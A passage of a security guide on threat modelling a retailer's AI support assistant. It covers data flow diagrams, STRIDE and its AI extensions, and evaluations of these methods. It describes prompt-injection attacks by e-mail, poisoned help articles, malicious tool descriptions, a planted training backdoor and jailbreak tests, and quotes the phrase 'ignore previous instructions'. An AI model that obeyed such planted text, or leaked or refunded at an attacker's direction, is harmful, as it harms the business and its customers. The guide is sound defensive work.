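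Under this rule, a tool that drafts product descriptions from the retailer's own catalogue, for a copywriter to edit, gets a light review. A tool that summarises a customer's e-mails next to the order record, for an employee to read, gets a standard review, as long as the summary can't load pictures. The support assistant has all three of Meta's properties, so it gets a deep review. A team that followed Meta's rule strictly would have to redesign the assistant.

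The existing intake score still applies, and the product gets the deeper of the two reviews. An internal tool that only reads salary records would get too light a review if it were scored on the AI questions alone.

A form also misses products whose teams don't fill it in. Somebody may switch on an AI feature in software the company bought years ago, or pay to try out a model with a company credit card. ETSI requires an inventory of assets and the connections between them. The retailer can check its inventory against invoices from model providers and the list of access keys it has issued, then ask the owner of anything unexpected to complete the form.

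### Changes that reopen a review

Many companies start a review when an engineer changes code. This works for the address page, where nearly every change in behaviour begins in the code. The assistant's behaviour also depends on things that people change outside the code.

| Change | Example | Would a code-change trigger catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider moves the model name in the retailer's code to a newer model | No, unless the code names a fixed version |
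| Tool | The assistant gains a tool for issuing vouchers | Usually, but not if an outside supplier changes a tool it already runs |
| Data source | A content manager adds manufacturers' manuals to the help articles | Often not |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | A support manager rewrites the refund policy in an administration screen | Only if the prompt is stored with the code |
| Permission | An administrator lets the refund key act on business accounts | No |

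Tools run by outside suppliers are easy to overlook. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which each tool's server supplies a description for the model to read. Schneider warns of a "rug pull", in which the description is harmless when the company approves the tool but contains malicious instructions a week later, even though none of the company's own code has changed. He recommends pinning the approved description so that any later change shows up.

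Permission changes also bypass code review in ordinary software, but they matter more with an agent because an outsider may be able to influence how the agent uses the permissions an administrator grants.

ETSI requires threat modelling to deal with any risk that arises when someone adds or updates a setting, at any stage of a system's life. It recommends that developers test a major update as if it were a new model and keep a log of changes to system prompts. The standard does not define "major", so the retailer has to decide which updates count as major.

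If a support manager edits the prompt every week, the team would soon be unable to keep up with a full review each time. A reopened review can start with a quick check of whether any intake answer has changed and whether the system diagram is still right. If the answers and diagram still hold, an engineer notes the change and closes the review. A new model version is an exception because the assistant may behave differently even though the answers and diagram stay the same, so the team has to run its tests again. ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use.

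Each night, a small program could compare the retailer's live model version, tool descriptions, data sources, system prompt and permissions with the approved ones, and open a ticket if any differ. The retailer then wouldn't have to rely on people reporting their own changes.

### Drawing the support assistant

Microsoft advises teams to model the system as it really operates, since design documents tend to simplify it. The easiest way to do this for the assistant is to follow one e-mail through it. The details and figures here are illustrative and describe a draft design, before the team has chosen its controls.

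A customer's e-mail first reaches the conversation service, an ordinary program that the retailer wrote. The service matches the sender's address to a customer account and removes any attachments, because the assistant needs only text. The hosted model can also read images, and ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from functions that a product doesn't use.

The service then assembles the prompt. The diagram should show this step as a separate process, with one arrow for each part of the context, including the tool descriptions and the saved summary. Each arrow needs a label showing who could have written the text, which is the support manager for the system prompt and anyone for the e-mail.

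Retrieval adds the index of help articles to the diagram as a data store. The designers in Hernan and colleagues' example forgot the people who read a database, but with an AI product it is easier to forget the people who write to one. Forty employees can edit the retailer's articles, and manufacturers supply some of the text.

Memory is another store, and it needs arrows in both directions. After each conversation the model writes a summary, which the service saves under the customer's account and adds to the context next time. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) suggests asking how a system keeps one user's memory apart from another's. In the draft, the only separation is the account number that the service matched to the sender's address.

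The assistant has three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and send an e-mail. Each tool needs its own process and arrow in the diagram, because a single arrow labelled "tools" would not distinguish reading an order from spending money. Díaz and colleagues want developers to record whether an action only reads or also changes something, and whether it handles sensitive data.

The service runs these tools with the retailer's credentials because the model has none of its own. The diagram should show what each credential permits, which may be far more than the team intends to use. For example, the refund tool's code stops the assistant from refunding more than $200 without approval, but the tool's key could be used to refund any order in full. Developers need this information to meet ETSI's requirement that they limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs and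 assess the risk of those permissions.

The model's supplier is outside the retailer's boundary, and the whole context crosses that boundary at every call. If an average conversation takes four calls, the context crosses 200,000 times a day. The Shostack + Friends Blog identifies the information disclosed in each call as the main worry for companies that use somebody else's model.

Logs are a data store too, and a sensitive one, because they hold customers' messages and order details. The diagram should include the support and security staff who read the logs.

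For a refund above $200, the service asks an employee to approve or refuse the request. The diagram should show where that employee's information comes from. In the draft, the employee sees a summary that the model wrote. If a customer's e-mail has misled the model, the summary may mislead the employee in the same way. Adding a data flow directly from the order database to the approval screen, drawn as an arrow, would give the employee independent information to check.

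This table sets out the whole draft.

| Data flow | What crosses | Credential | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to conversation service | E-mail text | None; the service matches the sender's address | Public internet to retailer |
| Help-article index to service | Two or three articles | Read-only key | Text from 40 employees and several manufacturers to the context |
| Memory store to service, and back | Summary of earlier conversations | Key that reads and writes every customer's summary | Earlier conversations to the present one |
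| Order database to service | Name, address, items and payment status | Read-only account that covers all orders | Order system to the context |
| Service to model provider, and back | Whole context out; a reply or tool request back | Provider's access key | Retailer to outside company |
| Service to payment service | Order number and amount | Key that can refund any order in full; the tool's code applies the $200 limit | Model's request to the movement of money |
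| Service to customer | Reply by e-mail | Key that can send to any address from the support account | Retailer to public internet |
| Service to employee, and back | Refund request above $200 with the model's summary; a decision back | Employee's own login | Model's output to human decision |
| Service to logs, and on to staff | Contexts, replies and tool requests | Write-only key for the service; staff logins for readers | Customer data to staff outside the conversation |

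### Prompt assembly as a security boundary

Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a security boundary because systems retrieve, transform, store and reuse text, and at each step someone may assume that an earlier step has already established whether the text can be trusted.

Suppose a customer writes that a manager once promised her free returns for life. The model summarises this as "customer has free returns for life", and the service saves the summary. In a conversation a month later, that sentence appears in the context among the retailer's own notes, so the customer's claim has become a company record even though each program worked as its developers intended.

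Treating prompt assembly as a boundary means that the service checks each piece of text as it goes into the prompt. Each piece should have a label showing where it came from and how far to trust it, and a summary of a customer's words should keep the customer's label. If a piece has no known source, the service can leave it out. These checks can't ensure that the model's output follows the labels, but the service can still limit and record what the model receives.

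A diagram with one box labelled "model" leaves out nearly all of this. It would show an e-mail going in and a reply or refund coming out. Nobody looking at it would ask who can edit a help article, because the articles aren't shown. The service pays the refunds, but the diagram would suggest that the model does. The difference matters because the service is ordinary code that can check an amount or reject an order number.

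Even after splitting the box, a team can review each part separately and miss an attack that runs through several of them. Schneider argues that this is how the Copilot flaw arose. The e-mail intake, retrieval, model call and tool connections could each pass a review, yet together they sent out private data. He presents no review records from Microsoft, so this is his interpretation, but the order of events supports it. For the assistant, the reviewers should trace each piece of outside text from where it enters to every place it could reach.

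### Whether AI needs new symbols

Shostack argues that data flow diagrams need no extension for language models or for the servers that supply their tools. His example is a product that runs a downloaded model. The product's front end, the program that runs the model and the stored model all fit into a conventional diagram, and he draws a box around the parts where PHANTOM-B applies. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* also uses a data flow diagram, with an adapted version of STRIDE.

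Schneider's method divides an agent into five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages between agents. He treats every handover between zones as a trust boundary and says that a diagram showing none of these boundaries is only a component diagram. He says that STRIDE still works for the individual components and does not propose to replace it.

The support assistant supports Shostack's claim that the existing symbols are enough. All nine rows of the table fit the notation. For example, prompt assembly is a process, memory is a data store and the model provider is an outside party. Shostack's own example is a weaker test because it contains no retrieval, memory or tools. A standard arrow also doesn't show that the text it carries might act as an instruction once it reaches the model. The labels that identify the text's author add this warning, and a team can use them in any drawing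 tool. Schneider's zones are a useful check for missing parts. The assistant has only one agent, so it should have at least one part in four of the five zones.

Teams that ask a language model to draw the diagram should check its trust boundaries first. Shostack mentions a student who called an AI-made diagram "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed.

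### What Microsoft's development lifecycle asks for

Microsoft has required its teams to follow its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) since 2004, and the ordinary SDL already includes some of this work. Microsoft's *Learn about security and privacy by design* describes up-to-date threat models for all major components and features, and manual review of all source code.

In February 2026 Microsoft announced an extension for AI with six areas of work: threat modelling, observability (seeing what a running system is doing), protection of memory, agents' identities and access, model publishing, and safe shutdown. It also names six "pillars", such as research, policy and collaboration, but these describe how Microsoft organises the work and contain nothing for a product team to check.

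In the announcement, Microsoft promised practical guidance on the six areas in the following months. The announcement includes no intake questions or levels of review. The company warns that new models and tools outpace traditional reviews, but doesn't say which changes should start a new review. Microsoft justifies this looseness by saying that AI systems vary so much that teams must adapt the requirements to their own products. That is reasonable for a company of Microsoft's size, which has specialists to help each team, but a retailer with three security engineers needs something closer to a checklist.

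Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a separate guide for other organisations, is a little more specific. It calls on teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design, as the assistant's table does. It also notes drawbacks, including slower responses and more work for the people who review logs and approve actions.

The most concrete guidance so far is Microsoft's follow-up on observability, which uses an example to show why the usual monitoring isn't enough. One agent fetches a web page containing hidden instructions and passes the text to a second agent, which forwards confidential documents to outsiders. The system reports no errors because every program is running normally. To reconstruct such an attack, a company needs a record of the prompts and replies, the source of each retrieved text, the tools the agent used and their inputs, and the permissions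 in force at the time. Each conversation also needs a single identifier throughout, and if a system has memory, the records have to be linked for as long as the memory lasts.

Microsoft wants this to be a condition of release, and suggests that a system may not be ready if its owners cannot reconstruct what an agent did. It lets each company decide how long to keep the records, based on its privacy and legal duties. It also recommends its own products in several steps, though a company can keep the same records with other software.

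The retailer can try this before launch by picking one test refund and asking an engineer to explain it from the logs alone. The engineer should be able to find the e-mail that led to the refund, the versions of the help articles the model read, the amount it requested and the key used to pay the refund.

Reading all 50,000 daily conversations after launch would take more than 800 hours a day, at one minute each. The Shostack + Friends Blog dismisses advice to "regularly monitor and review the LLM outputs" as something businesses will not fund. Microsoft's guidance partly addresses that objection by having software learn the normal pattern of tool use and alert staff when it changes. The assistant's team would then investigate a sudden rise in refunds, but the software could treat a handful of wrong refunds each day as normal.

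## Turning framework entries into threats in STRIDE

"Prompt injection" is a catalogue heading that applies to nearly every product containing a language model, so it is too general for an engineer to fix. The retailer's team first has to connect it to the diagram by working out who could inject text into this assistant, where the text would enter and what the assistant could then do.

### The form of a threat statement

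A usable threat statement covers who or what causes the threat, where it enters the system, what the system then does and what harm follows. AWS uses much the same pattern as Microsoft, in which a source with certain prerequisites, such as a customer account, can take an action that leads to an impact on particular assets.

This pattern has no separate place for the entry point, although a writer can include it in the action, as in the AWS documentation's example "inject SQL queries into the search parameter". For an AI product, the entry point should have its own place, because the same malicious sentence could reach the assistant in an e-mail, a help article or a saved summary, each controlled by different people.

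A team in a hurry might write:

> Prompt injection could compromise the assistant.

Nobody could test that, or tell when an engineer had fixed it. A better version is:

> A customer who writes instructions into an e-mail about a real order can make the assistant request a refund that the order doesn't qualify for. The conversation service pays the refund, and the retailer loses up to $200.

A tester can send that e-mail and see whether any money moves. The statement also shows that the conversation service pays the refund, so an engineer knows that ordinary code could stop the payment.

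### Five threats to the support assistant

The team's session would produce more threats, but these five cover the main ways an AI product can go wrong. The details are illustrative.

| Threat | Cause | Where it enters | What the system does | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: refund by e-mail | A customer with an ordinary account | Text of an e-mail | The model requests a refund that the order doesn't qualify for, and the service pays it | The retailer loses up to $200 each time |
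| T2: leaked order | A customer with an ordinary account | Text of an e-mail | The assistant looks up a stranger's order and e-mails the details to the customer | The stranger loses control of a name, an address and a list of purchases |
| T3: altered help article | An employee who can edit articles, a thief with that employee's login, or a manufacturer that supplies text | Help-article index | The assistant gives out a swindler's phone number as the returns line | Customers hand their card details to the swindler |
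| T4: planted behaviour | Someone who slipped text into the model's training data | The provider's model, before the retailer first called it | The model requests refunds it would otherwise refuse whenever a certain phrase appears | The retailer loses money, and the e-mails look harmless |
| T5: misstated policy | No attacker; the model makes a mistake | The model's own output | The assistant tells a customer that the 30-day return period is 90 days, then pays the refund | The retailer loses money and has made a promise it didn't intend |

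T1 and T2 come from the same catalogue entry and enter in the same way. They are separate threats because they cause different harm through different tools, and a tighter refund limit would not protect the order data.

Microsoft's description of a well-written threat begins with the attacker, so a team that followed it strictly could not record T5. AWS defines the source more broadly, as the actor or origin of the threat, so a model's mistake counts.

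### What the mapping to STRIDE loses

A STRIDE category is useful partly because engineers know the usual remedies for it. For the assistant, those remedies often miss the problem.

| Threat | STRIDE category | Usual remedy | Why it falls short here |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Elevation of privilege | Check the user's permissions | The assistant has permission to issue refunds and uses it on the customer's behalf |
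| T2 | Information disclosure | Encrypt the data and restrict who can read it | The assistant's account can read every order |
| T3 | Tampering | Block or detect unauthorised changes | The person who changed the article may have had permission to edit it |
| T4 | Tampering | Check that nobody has altered the software since its release | The provider is running the genuine model, and the planted behaviour is part of it |
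| T5 | None | None | Nobody changed, stole or blocked anything |

A team could also miss T4 altogether. The retailer's diagram shows the model provider as an outside party, and Hernan and colleagues check outside parties only for spoofing and repudiation. The team would check the arrow from the provider for tampering, but that covers only someone altering a reply on its way to the retailer. No step in the procedure would lead the team to ask what happened to the model during training.

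T5 is the hardest to place. It isn't tampering, because nobody has changed data or code without permission, although a wrong answer does look like a loss of integrity. It isn't elevation of privilege either, because the retailer has authorised the assistant to pay refunds. A team could go through all six categories and never record T5, even though it may cost the retailer money every day.

Infosecurity Magazine attributes this kind of gap to STRIDE's assumptions that software is deterministic and that attacks end in the loss of a security property. The lack of an attacker is only part of the difficulty. If the assistant accidentally sent one customer's order details to another, the team would still classify it as information disclosure because confidential data had leaked. A false statement about refunds is harder to classify because it doesn't expose data or block anyone's access.

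Microsoft's guidance still lets the team include T5 in the threat model. Microsoft counts correct responses and users' trust among the assets a team should protect, and it describes threat modelling as preparation for real-world failures as well as attacks. If the retailer lists "customers hear the right refund policy" as an asset, T5 damages that asset. The team can then record T5 with "none" in the STRIDE column, because calling it tampering would send an engineer looking for an intruder.

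Specialists disagree about the STRIDE category for even ordinary prompt injection. The security company Sophos lists it under both spoofing and tampering. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) treats it as elevation of privilege. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) puts an e-mail with hidden instructions for an agent in four categories: tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. All of these choices are defensible, because a category can describe either how the attack works or what it achieves. But a manager who compares two products by counting their findings in each category may only be measuring differences in how the two teams classify threats.

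### The case for new categories or layers

Some specialists think gaps like these mean STRIDE itself needs to change. In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) add a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and context poisoning (planting misleading text in what the model reads). They argue that STRIDE has no built-in support for such threats, so a team may not discover them until late in development.

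A separate category does ensure that somebody asks about injection. With plain STRIDE, T1 comes up only if someone considering elevation of privilege happens to think of an e-mail. The new category helps much less with T5, which is an honest mistake. The category consists of attacks, so a team could include T5 only by stretching "unsafe use of tools".

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep STRIDE's six letters but redefine them. Tampering becomes data or model poisoning, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data by querying the model repeatedly.

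These meanings are too narrow for the support assistant. T2 leaks a record from the order database, which the model never trained on, so it is not model inversion. Spoofing now means impersonating a model, for example with a fake service that offers free access and records what people type. The assistant's more obvious weakness is that it identifies customers by e-mail address, which a stranger might forge. A team should therefore use the new meanings alongside the old ones. It should also note which STRIDE-AI it used, because Bandara and colleagues cite an unrelated 2021 method with the same name.

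MAESTRO divides the system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats, instead of dividing the threats into categories. Huang (2025) proposed it through the Cloud Security Alliance in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, which argues that STRIDE lacks the scope for data poisoning and struggles with autonomous behaviour and with agents that affect one another.

| Layer | What it covers | In the support assistant |
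|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying AI models | The hosted model (T4) |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, search indexes and retrieval | Help articles and saved summaries (T3) |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | The code that connects the model to its tools |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers and cloud services that run agents | The retailer's servers |
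| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Logs of conversations and refunds |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all the other layers | Logins, keys and permissions |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and people that agents deal with | Customers, refunds and outgoing e-mail (T1, T2) |

Working through the layers makes a team look at parts of the system it might forget. Layer 5, for instance, includes leaks of sensitive data through logs, a risk for the retailer that none of the five threats covers. A careful STRIDE pass would also find this risk, since the diagram shows the logs as a data store.

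The layers are also meant to expose attacks that pass through several parts of a system. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that can run commands on a server. An ordinary code scanner reports that the program runs commands, but it doesn't detect that a stranger's message can influence which command the model chooses. T1 follows much the same path, from an e-mail through the model to the refund tool. A team can find this path by following the arrows on its existing diagram, although MAESTRO gives it another reason to do so.

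People using MAESTRO can still disagree about which layer a threat belongs in. Huang puts the misuse of an agent's tools in layer 7. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from a security consultancy, places an agent with too many permissions in layer 6 and later describes excessive permissions as a layer 4 problem. Some of the lists would also be of little use to the retailer. All seven of Huang's threats for layer 6 concern AI systems that do security work, and the retailer has none of these systems. Several of his threats for layer 7 concern marketplaces where people find and pay for agents.

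MAESTRO is still changing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which went out for open peer review in June, has ten layers in three groups. A team that adopted the seven-layer version last year would have to redo its mapping.

### The case for STRIDE and a short list

The other side keeps STRIDE as it is and adds a short list such as PHANTOM-B. Shostack intends its items as prompts rather than categories, so a team doesn't have to classify the threats it finds. That removes much of the difficulty with T5. "Hallucination" should make someone think of a misstated policy, and "over-reliance" should make them ask why the refund goes out without a check. "Training issues" covers T4, which the outside-party rule would have missed.

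The other argument, like Dandy's complaint about long catalogues, is about time. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack claims that a team can apply his list to any language-model product in under an hour. He says he developed and validated it with the largest cloud companies and major financial institutions, but he publishes no results from that work.

Bishop Fox takes a position between the two camps, using a flight-booking agent as its example. If the agent only passes requests to an internal database, replacing it with ordinary software would barely change the threats, so STRIDE is enough. Once the agent can buy tickets from outside companies, Bishop Fox recommends adding MAESTRO. It argues that the agent then acts as a process, a data store, a data flow and a person at once, which makes it hard to tell which STRIDE checks apply.

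This objection is fair for a diagram that shows the whole agent as one box, but weaker for the retailer's diagram, which already separates the model, the memory and each tool. Bishop Fox does cover mistakes like T5, though. It puts a flight to the wrong San Jose, or a ticket for the wrong employee, in layer 7. Huang's own list for that layer includes almost no such mistakes, so a team working only from the list could easily miss them.

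The case for the short list is stronger for the support assistant, because together with STRIDE it covers all five threats and the team has already put its questions on the working list. That case would weaken if the retailer's assistant began negotiating with suppliers' agents, because Huang lists dangers, such as agents colluding to fix prices, that neither STRIDE nor PHANTOM-B would readily bring to mind.

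### What the evaluations tested

Bandara and colleagues built software that applies ASTRIDE automatically. Several image-reading models each examine a system diagram and list its threats, and another language model combines the lists. To develop the image-reading models, the team used about 1,200 artificial examples, each a diagram with its threats labelled. Two-thirds were for training, and the rest were split equally between validation and testing.

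The paper reports that, during training, the models' output consistently matched the labels less closely on the validation examples than on the training examples. Bandara and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model has partly memorised its training examples. They also show a few sample results. In one, a model found only prompt injection in a diagram before training, but afterwards also found context poisoning and unsafe use of tools.

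Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification", but their results don't support this. They set aside about 200 examples for testing but don't report how many threats the models found, missed or wrongly reported. They also don't compare the models with human reviewers or with plain STRIDE. The training labels already included the new category, so a model that reports more of these threats after training has learned to use the label. The study doesn't address whether category A helps anyone find a threat that STRIDE would have missed.

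Moia and colleagues compared deployment scenarios instead of methods. They reviewed 198 publications on attacks and defences, then applied STRIDE on paper to four cases: developing a chatbot, running one on a user's device, building a model into a cloud application, and using an agent as a personal assistant. For each threat, they listed the STRIDE categories, possible defences and a severity score from 0 to 10 on the standard CVSS scale.

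The scores change with the design. Impersonating a user scores 6.4 in the cloud application but 5.0 on the user's own device, where the attacker needs physical access or malware. The e-mail with hidden instructions scores 7.1. Eight of the eleven threats to the agent fall under more than one STRIDE category, so the categories do little to distinguish them.

This is reasonable evidence that a team can describe most attacks on language-model systems using STRIDE's existing categories. It doesn't show that a team using STRIDE would think of those attacks, because Moia and colleagues had already collected them from the literature. They didn't attack a working system, and they left out harms such as hate speech that arise from a model's own behaviour. Nothing in their table for the agent resembles T5.

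Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a working chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' e-mails. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small model that anyone can download. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five types of attack, and ran each one three times because the model's answers vary. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed outside its task, revealed its standing instructions or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the replies and settled their disagreements by discussion.

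They then changed the software to strip markup, such as formatting tags, from the documents the chatbot retrieved and to place each e-mail between tags that marked it as a customer's text.

| Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak (asking the model to ignore its rules) | 70% | 10% |
| Payload splitting (spreading instructions across a message) | 90% | 20% |
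| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 20% |
| Indirect injection through documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

Some of these percentages can't be exact. Ten prompts run three times give 30 results, and 85% of 30 is 25.5. The figures may be rounded to the nearest 5%, but the paper doesn't say so.

The fall in direct jailbreaks is also puzzling, because both changes affect only retrieved documents and e-mails and should have done little against attacks typed into the chat. Perhaps the testers also delivered those attacks by e-mail, or changed something else at the same time. There was no second chatbot for testing each change separately.

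The drop from 80% to 15% therefore shows, at best, the effect of the controls. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say their method correctly predicted that indirect injection would be a critical risk, but researchers had already described that attack in 2023. A developer who had read the OWASP list could also have added the same tags and got the same result. All five types of attack fall under elevation of privilege, one of the method's six categories, so the experiment doesn't test the other five categories.

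It isn't a close test of T1 either. In the published example, the chatbot says it has made a customer an administrator and prints a list of users with their passwords. The paper mentions no tool or user database that would have let it do this, so the model may have made up the text. The retailer loses money if its assistant actually pays a refund, whereas a false claim to have paid one is a nuisance.

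The evidence for MAESTRO is a demonstration by people with a stake in it. Leath and Huang built the framework into their own code scanner and ran it on a sample agent with five kinds of tool. In about three seconds, the scanner found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. They say MAESTRO turned several apparently minor findings into serious ones, but they don't report what the scanner would have found with STRIDE alone. The scanner also covers only the first three layers in depth, because it analyses code rather than the running system. For another agent it produced 204 recommendations, the kind of output that Dandy's clients struggled to act on. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applied the seven layers to a prototype agent that monitors networks, so people outside the Cloud Security Alliance have at least used the framework.

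To test the methods, a researcher could give several teams the same diagram of a system with known flaws. Some teams would use plain STRIDE, while others would add category A, MAESTRO's layers or a short list. The researcher would count the flaws each team found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it spent. At least one flaw should be a mistake with no attacker, like T5, because the methods differ most on such mistakes.

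## Prompt injection and excessive agency in the threat model

T1 and T2 both depend on two weaknesses: prompt injection, which lets an outsider influence what the model tries to do, and excessive agency, which determines how much the model can do. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on agents, uses the term "authority amplification" for the way tools turn wrong text into wrong actions. A team should therefore review T1 and T2 together.

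### How indirect injection works

Indirect injection involves a user, an agent working on the user's task, and an outside source that the agent reads along the way. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority. Whoever writes a web page or supplies a tool's data is entitled to decide what that content says, but not what an agent reading it should do. Once their text is in the context, nothing in the model reliably stops them from directing the agent's actions.

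For example, a manufacturer may write the description of its own kettle in the retailer's help articles. If that text adds that anyone who asks about the kettle should get a full refund, the model may treat this as the retailer's policy. The customer who asks has done nothing wrong and never sees the instruction.

T1 and T2 are closer to direct injection, because the customer who writes the e-mail is also the person the assistant is serving. This makes them harder to prevent in one respect, because the retailer can tell the model to ignore instructions in a help article but not requests in customers' e-mails, which the assistant is there to handle. For example, if a customer writes "Please refund my kettle, which your manager has already approved", the assistant should consider the refund request without believing the claim that a manager approved it.

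### Following T1 and T2 through the diagram

The table follows both attacks through the draft design. The details are illustrative.

| Step | T1: refund by e-mail | T2: leaked order | What the draft checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The e-mail arrives | The text insists that an old order qualifies for a refund | The text asks for details of a stranger's order | Whether the sender's address matches an account |
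| The service assembles the prompt | The e-mail joins the returns policy and the order record | The e-mail joins the customer's own order record | Nothing |
| The model requests a tool | Refund $180 on this order | Look up the stranger's order number | Nothing |
| The service runs the tool | The payment service pays | The database returns the record, which enters the context | The $200 limit on refunds; nothing on lookups |
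| The effect | The retailer loses $180 | The model puts the stranger's address in a reply, and the service sends it | Nothing |

In T1, the model's request contains an order number and an amount, as a legitimate request would. The service can't identify the attack from the request alone, but it can check the order date against the returns policy without the model.

The best place to stop T2 is the order lookup. The service has already matched the sender to an account, so it can block lookups of anyone else's order. Once someone else's order is in the context, the service would have to search every outgoing reply for other people's details.

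Restricting the e-mail tool to the customer's own address would not stop T2, because the customer is the attacker. It would help against a stranger who forges a customer's address to ask about that customer's order. The reply would go to the real customer, whereas in the draft the stranger could get the model to send it elsewhere.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted content. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose the retailer's address page built a command by pasting in whatever postcode the customer typed. An attacker could type a quotation mark, which ends the postcode early, followed by another command, and the database would run it. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the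 command and the postcode to the database separately.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that comparing the two is dangerous because the remedy for SQL injection has no equivalent for language models. He finds that many people with web security experience misunderstand the difference. A prompt has no separation between instructions and data, and any tags around the customer's e-mail are simply more tokens. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" doesn't solve the problem either, since an attacker can reword them endlessly.

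This argument doesn't prove that the problem is permanent. A model that predicts tokens might still learn to disregard planted instructions nearly every time, and developers might one day build models with a separate channel for data. But a parameterised query protects the database whatever the attacker types, and nobody can currently offer that guarantee for a prompt.

David C also worries that AI products could repeat the history of SQL injection if companies add models to most of their applications without designing for prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites but before most of those sites had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to bring about safer defaults.

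### Assuming that an attacker can fool the model

A reviewer should spend less time on whether a particular injection would succeed and more on what would happen if it did. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 list similarly advises limiting what the model may do and where its output can go. David C finds the worst case by imagining that the attacker can use the model's tools directly.

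The retailer's team can try this by replacing the model on its diagram with a public web form. Nobody would approve a form that lets the public look up any order, refund any order up to $200, and send any message to any address from the retailer's support account.

The last button also leads the team to add a threat, T6, to the original five. A scammer could make the assistant write to other customers from the real support address and ask for their card details.

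Shops let employees issue refunds even though people can fool them, and that risk is one reason shops set refund limits for new staff. The assistant adds a further risk, because a text that fools it may work again for everyone who copies it, while a swindler has to persuade each employee separately. If people used such a text in 1% of a day's conversations to get $200 each time, the retailer would lose $100,000.

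The team can still consider likelihood when it rates the finding, because assuming the worst doesn't mean that every attack will succeed. If the worst case is still intolerable after the team has redesigned the tools, David C advises that the product may not be a good use for a language model.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The idea comes from a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*, in which Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler that let them name a file for its debugging output.

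The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not change. In UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, course material on the case, a user names the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to that file but not whether the user may, so the compiler overwrites the billing records.

T2 works the same way. The order database checks whether the conversation service is allowed to read the stranger's order, and the service is allowed to read every order. The service holds the credentials and the model's output determines how they are used, so the service and the model together are the deputy.

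*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused-deputy attack using a set R of pairs that record who may access what. The attack happens when an agent carries out a user's request to access a target that the agent may access but the user may not, meaning (agent, target) is in R and (user, target) is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary and gets the figures because the agent can read the personnel database.

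The definition fits T2 exactly but not T1. In T1, the customer has legitimate access because she is claiming a refund on her own order, but that order doesn't qualify. The service needs to check the refund rules as well as the customer's permissions.

The definition also starts from the logged-in user, so it fits indirect injection poorly. If the manufacturer's text causes a refund on the kettle, the customer and the order are both genuine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the attacker here as the effective initiator, acting with the user's authority. A reviewer therefore needs to ask whose text led to a tool call as well as who was logged in. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

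David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. This works well for a customer's e-mail, because the assistant could then do only what the customer could do from her own account page.

The rule is much harder to follow when the context contains text from several people. The manufacturer has no right to see any customer's order, so after reading the manufacturer's kettle article, the assistant could no longer look up the customer's kettle order. The retailer would have to keep suppliers' text out of conversations that use tools, or have an employee check the text and take responsibility for it.

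According to David C, developers can fix a classical confused deputy but not a language model, which is "inherently confusable". That description is fair, but the retailer can still fix much of the product around the model. If the lookup tool returns only orders belonging to the matched account, a customer who fools the model can't make it reveal any other orders through that tool, because the model never receives them.

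### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three root causes, and the 2026 edition keeps them. Excessive functionality means a tool can do things the task doesn't need. Excessive permissions means the tool's credentials allow too much. Excessive autonomy means high-impact actions take effect without independent approval.

OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's e-mail. Its developer chose a plugin that can also send messages, so a malicious e-mail can make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by choosing a plugin that can only read messages, using a login with read-only access, or requiring the user to press "send" on every draft.

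The retailer can't copy all of these because its assistant needs to send e-mail and issue refunds. Its team has to compare what each tool can do with what the task requires.

| Cause | Refund tool: draft | Refund tool: what the task needs | E-mail tool: draft | E-mail tool: what the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
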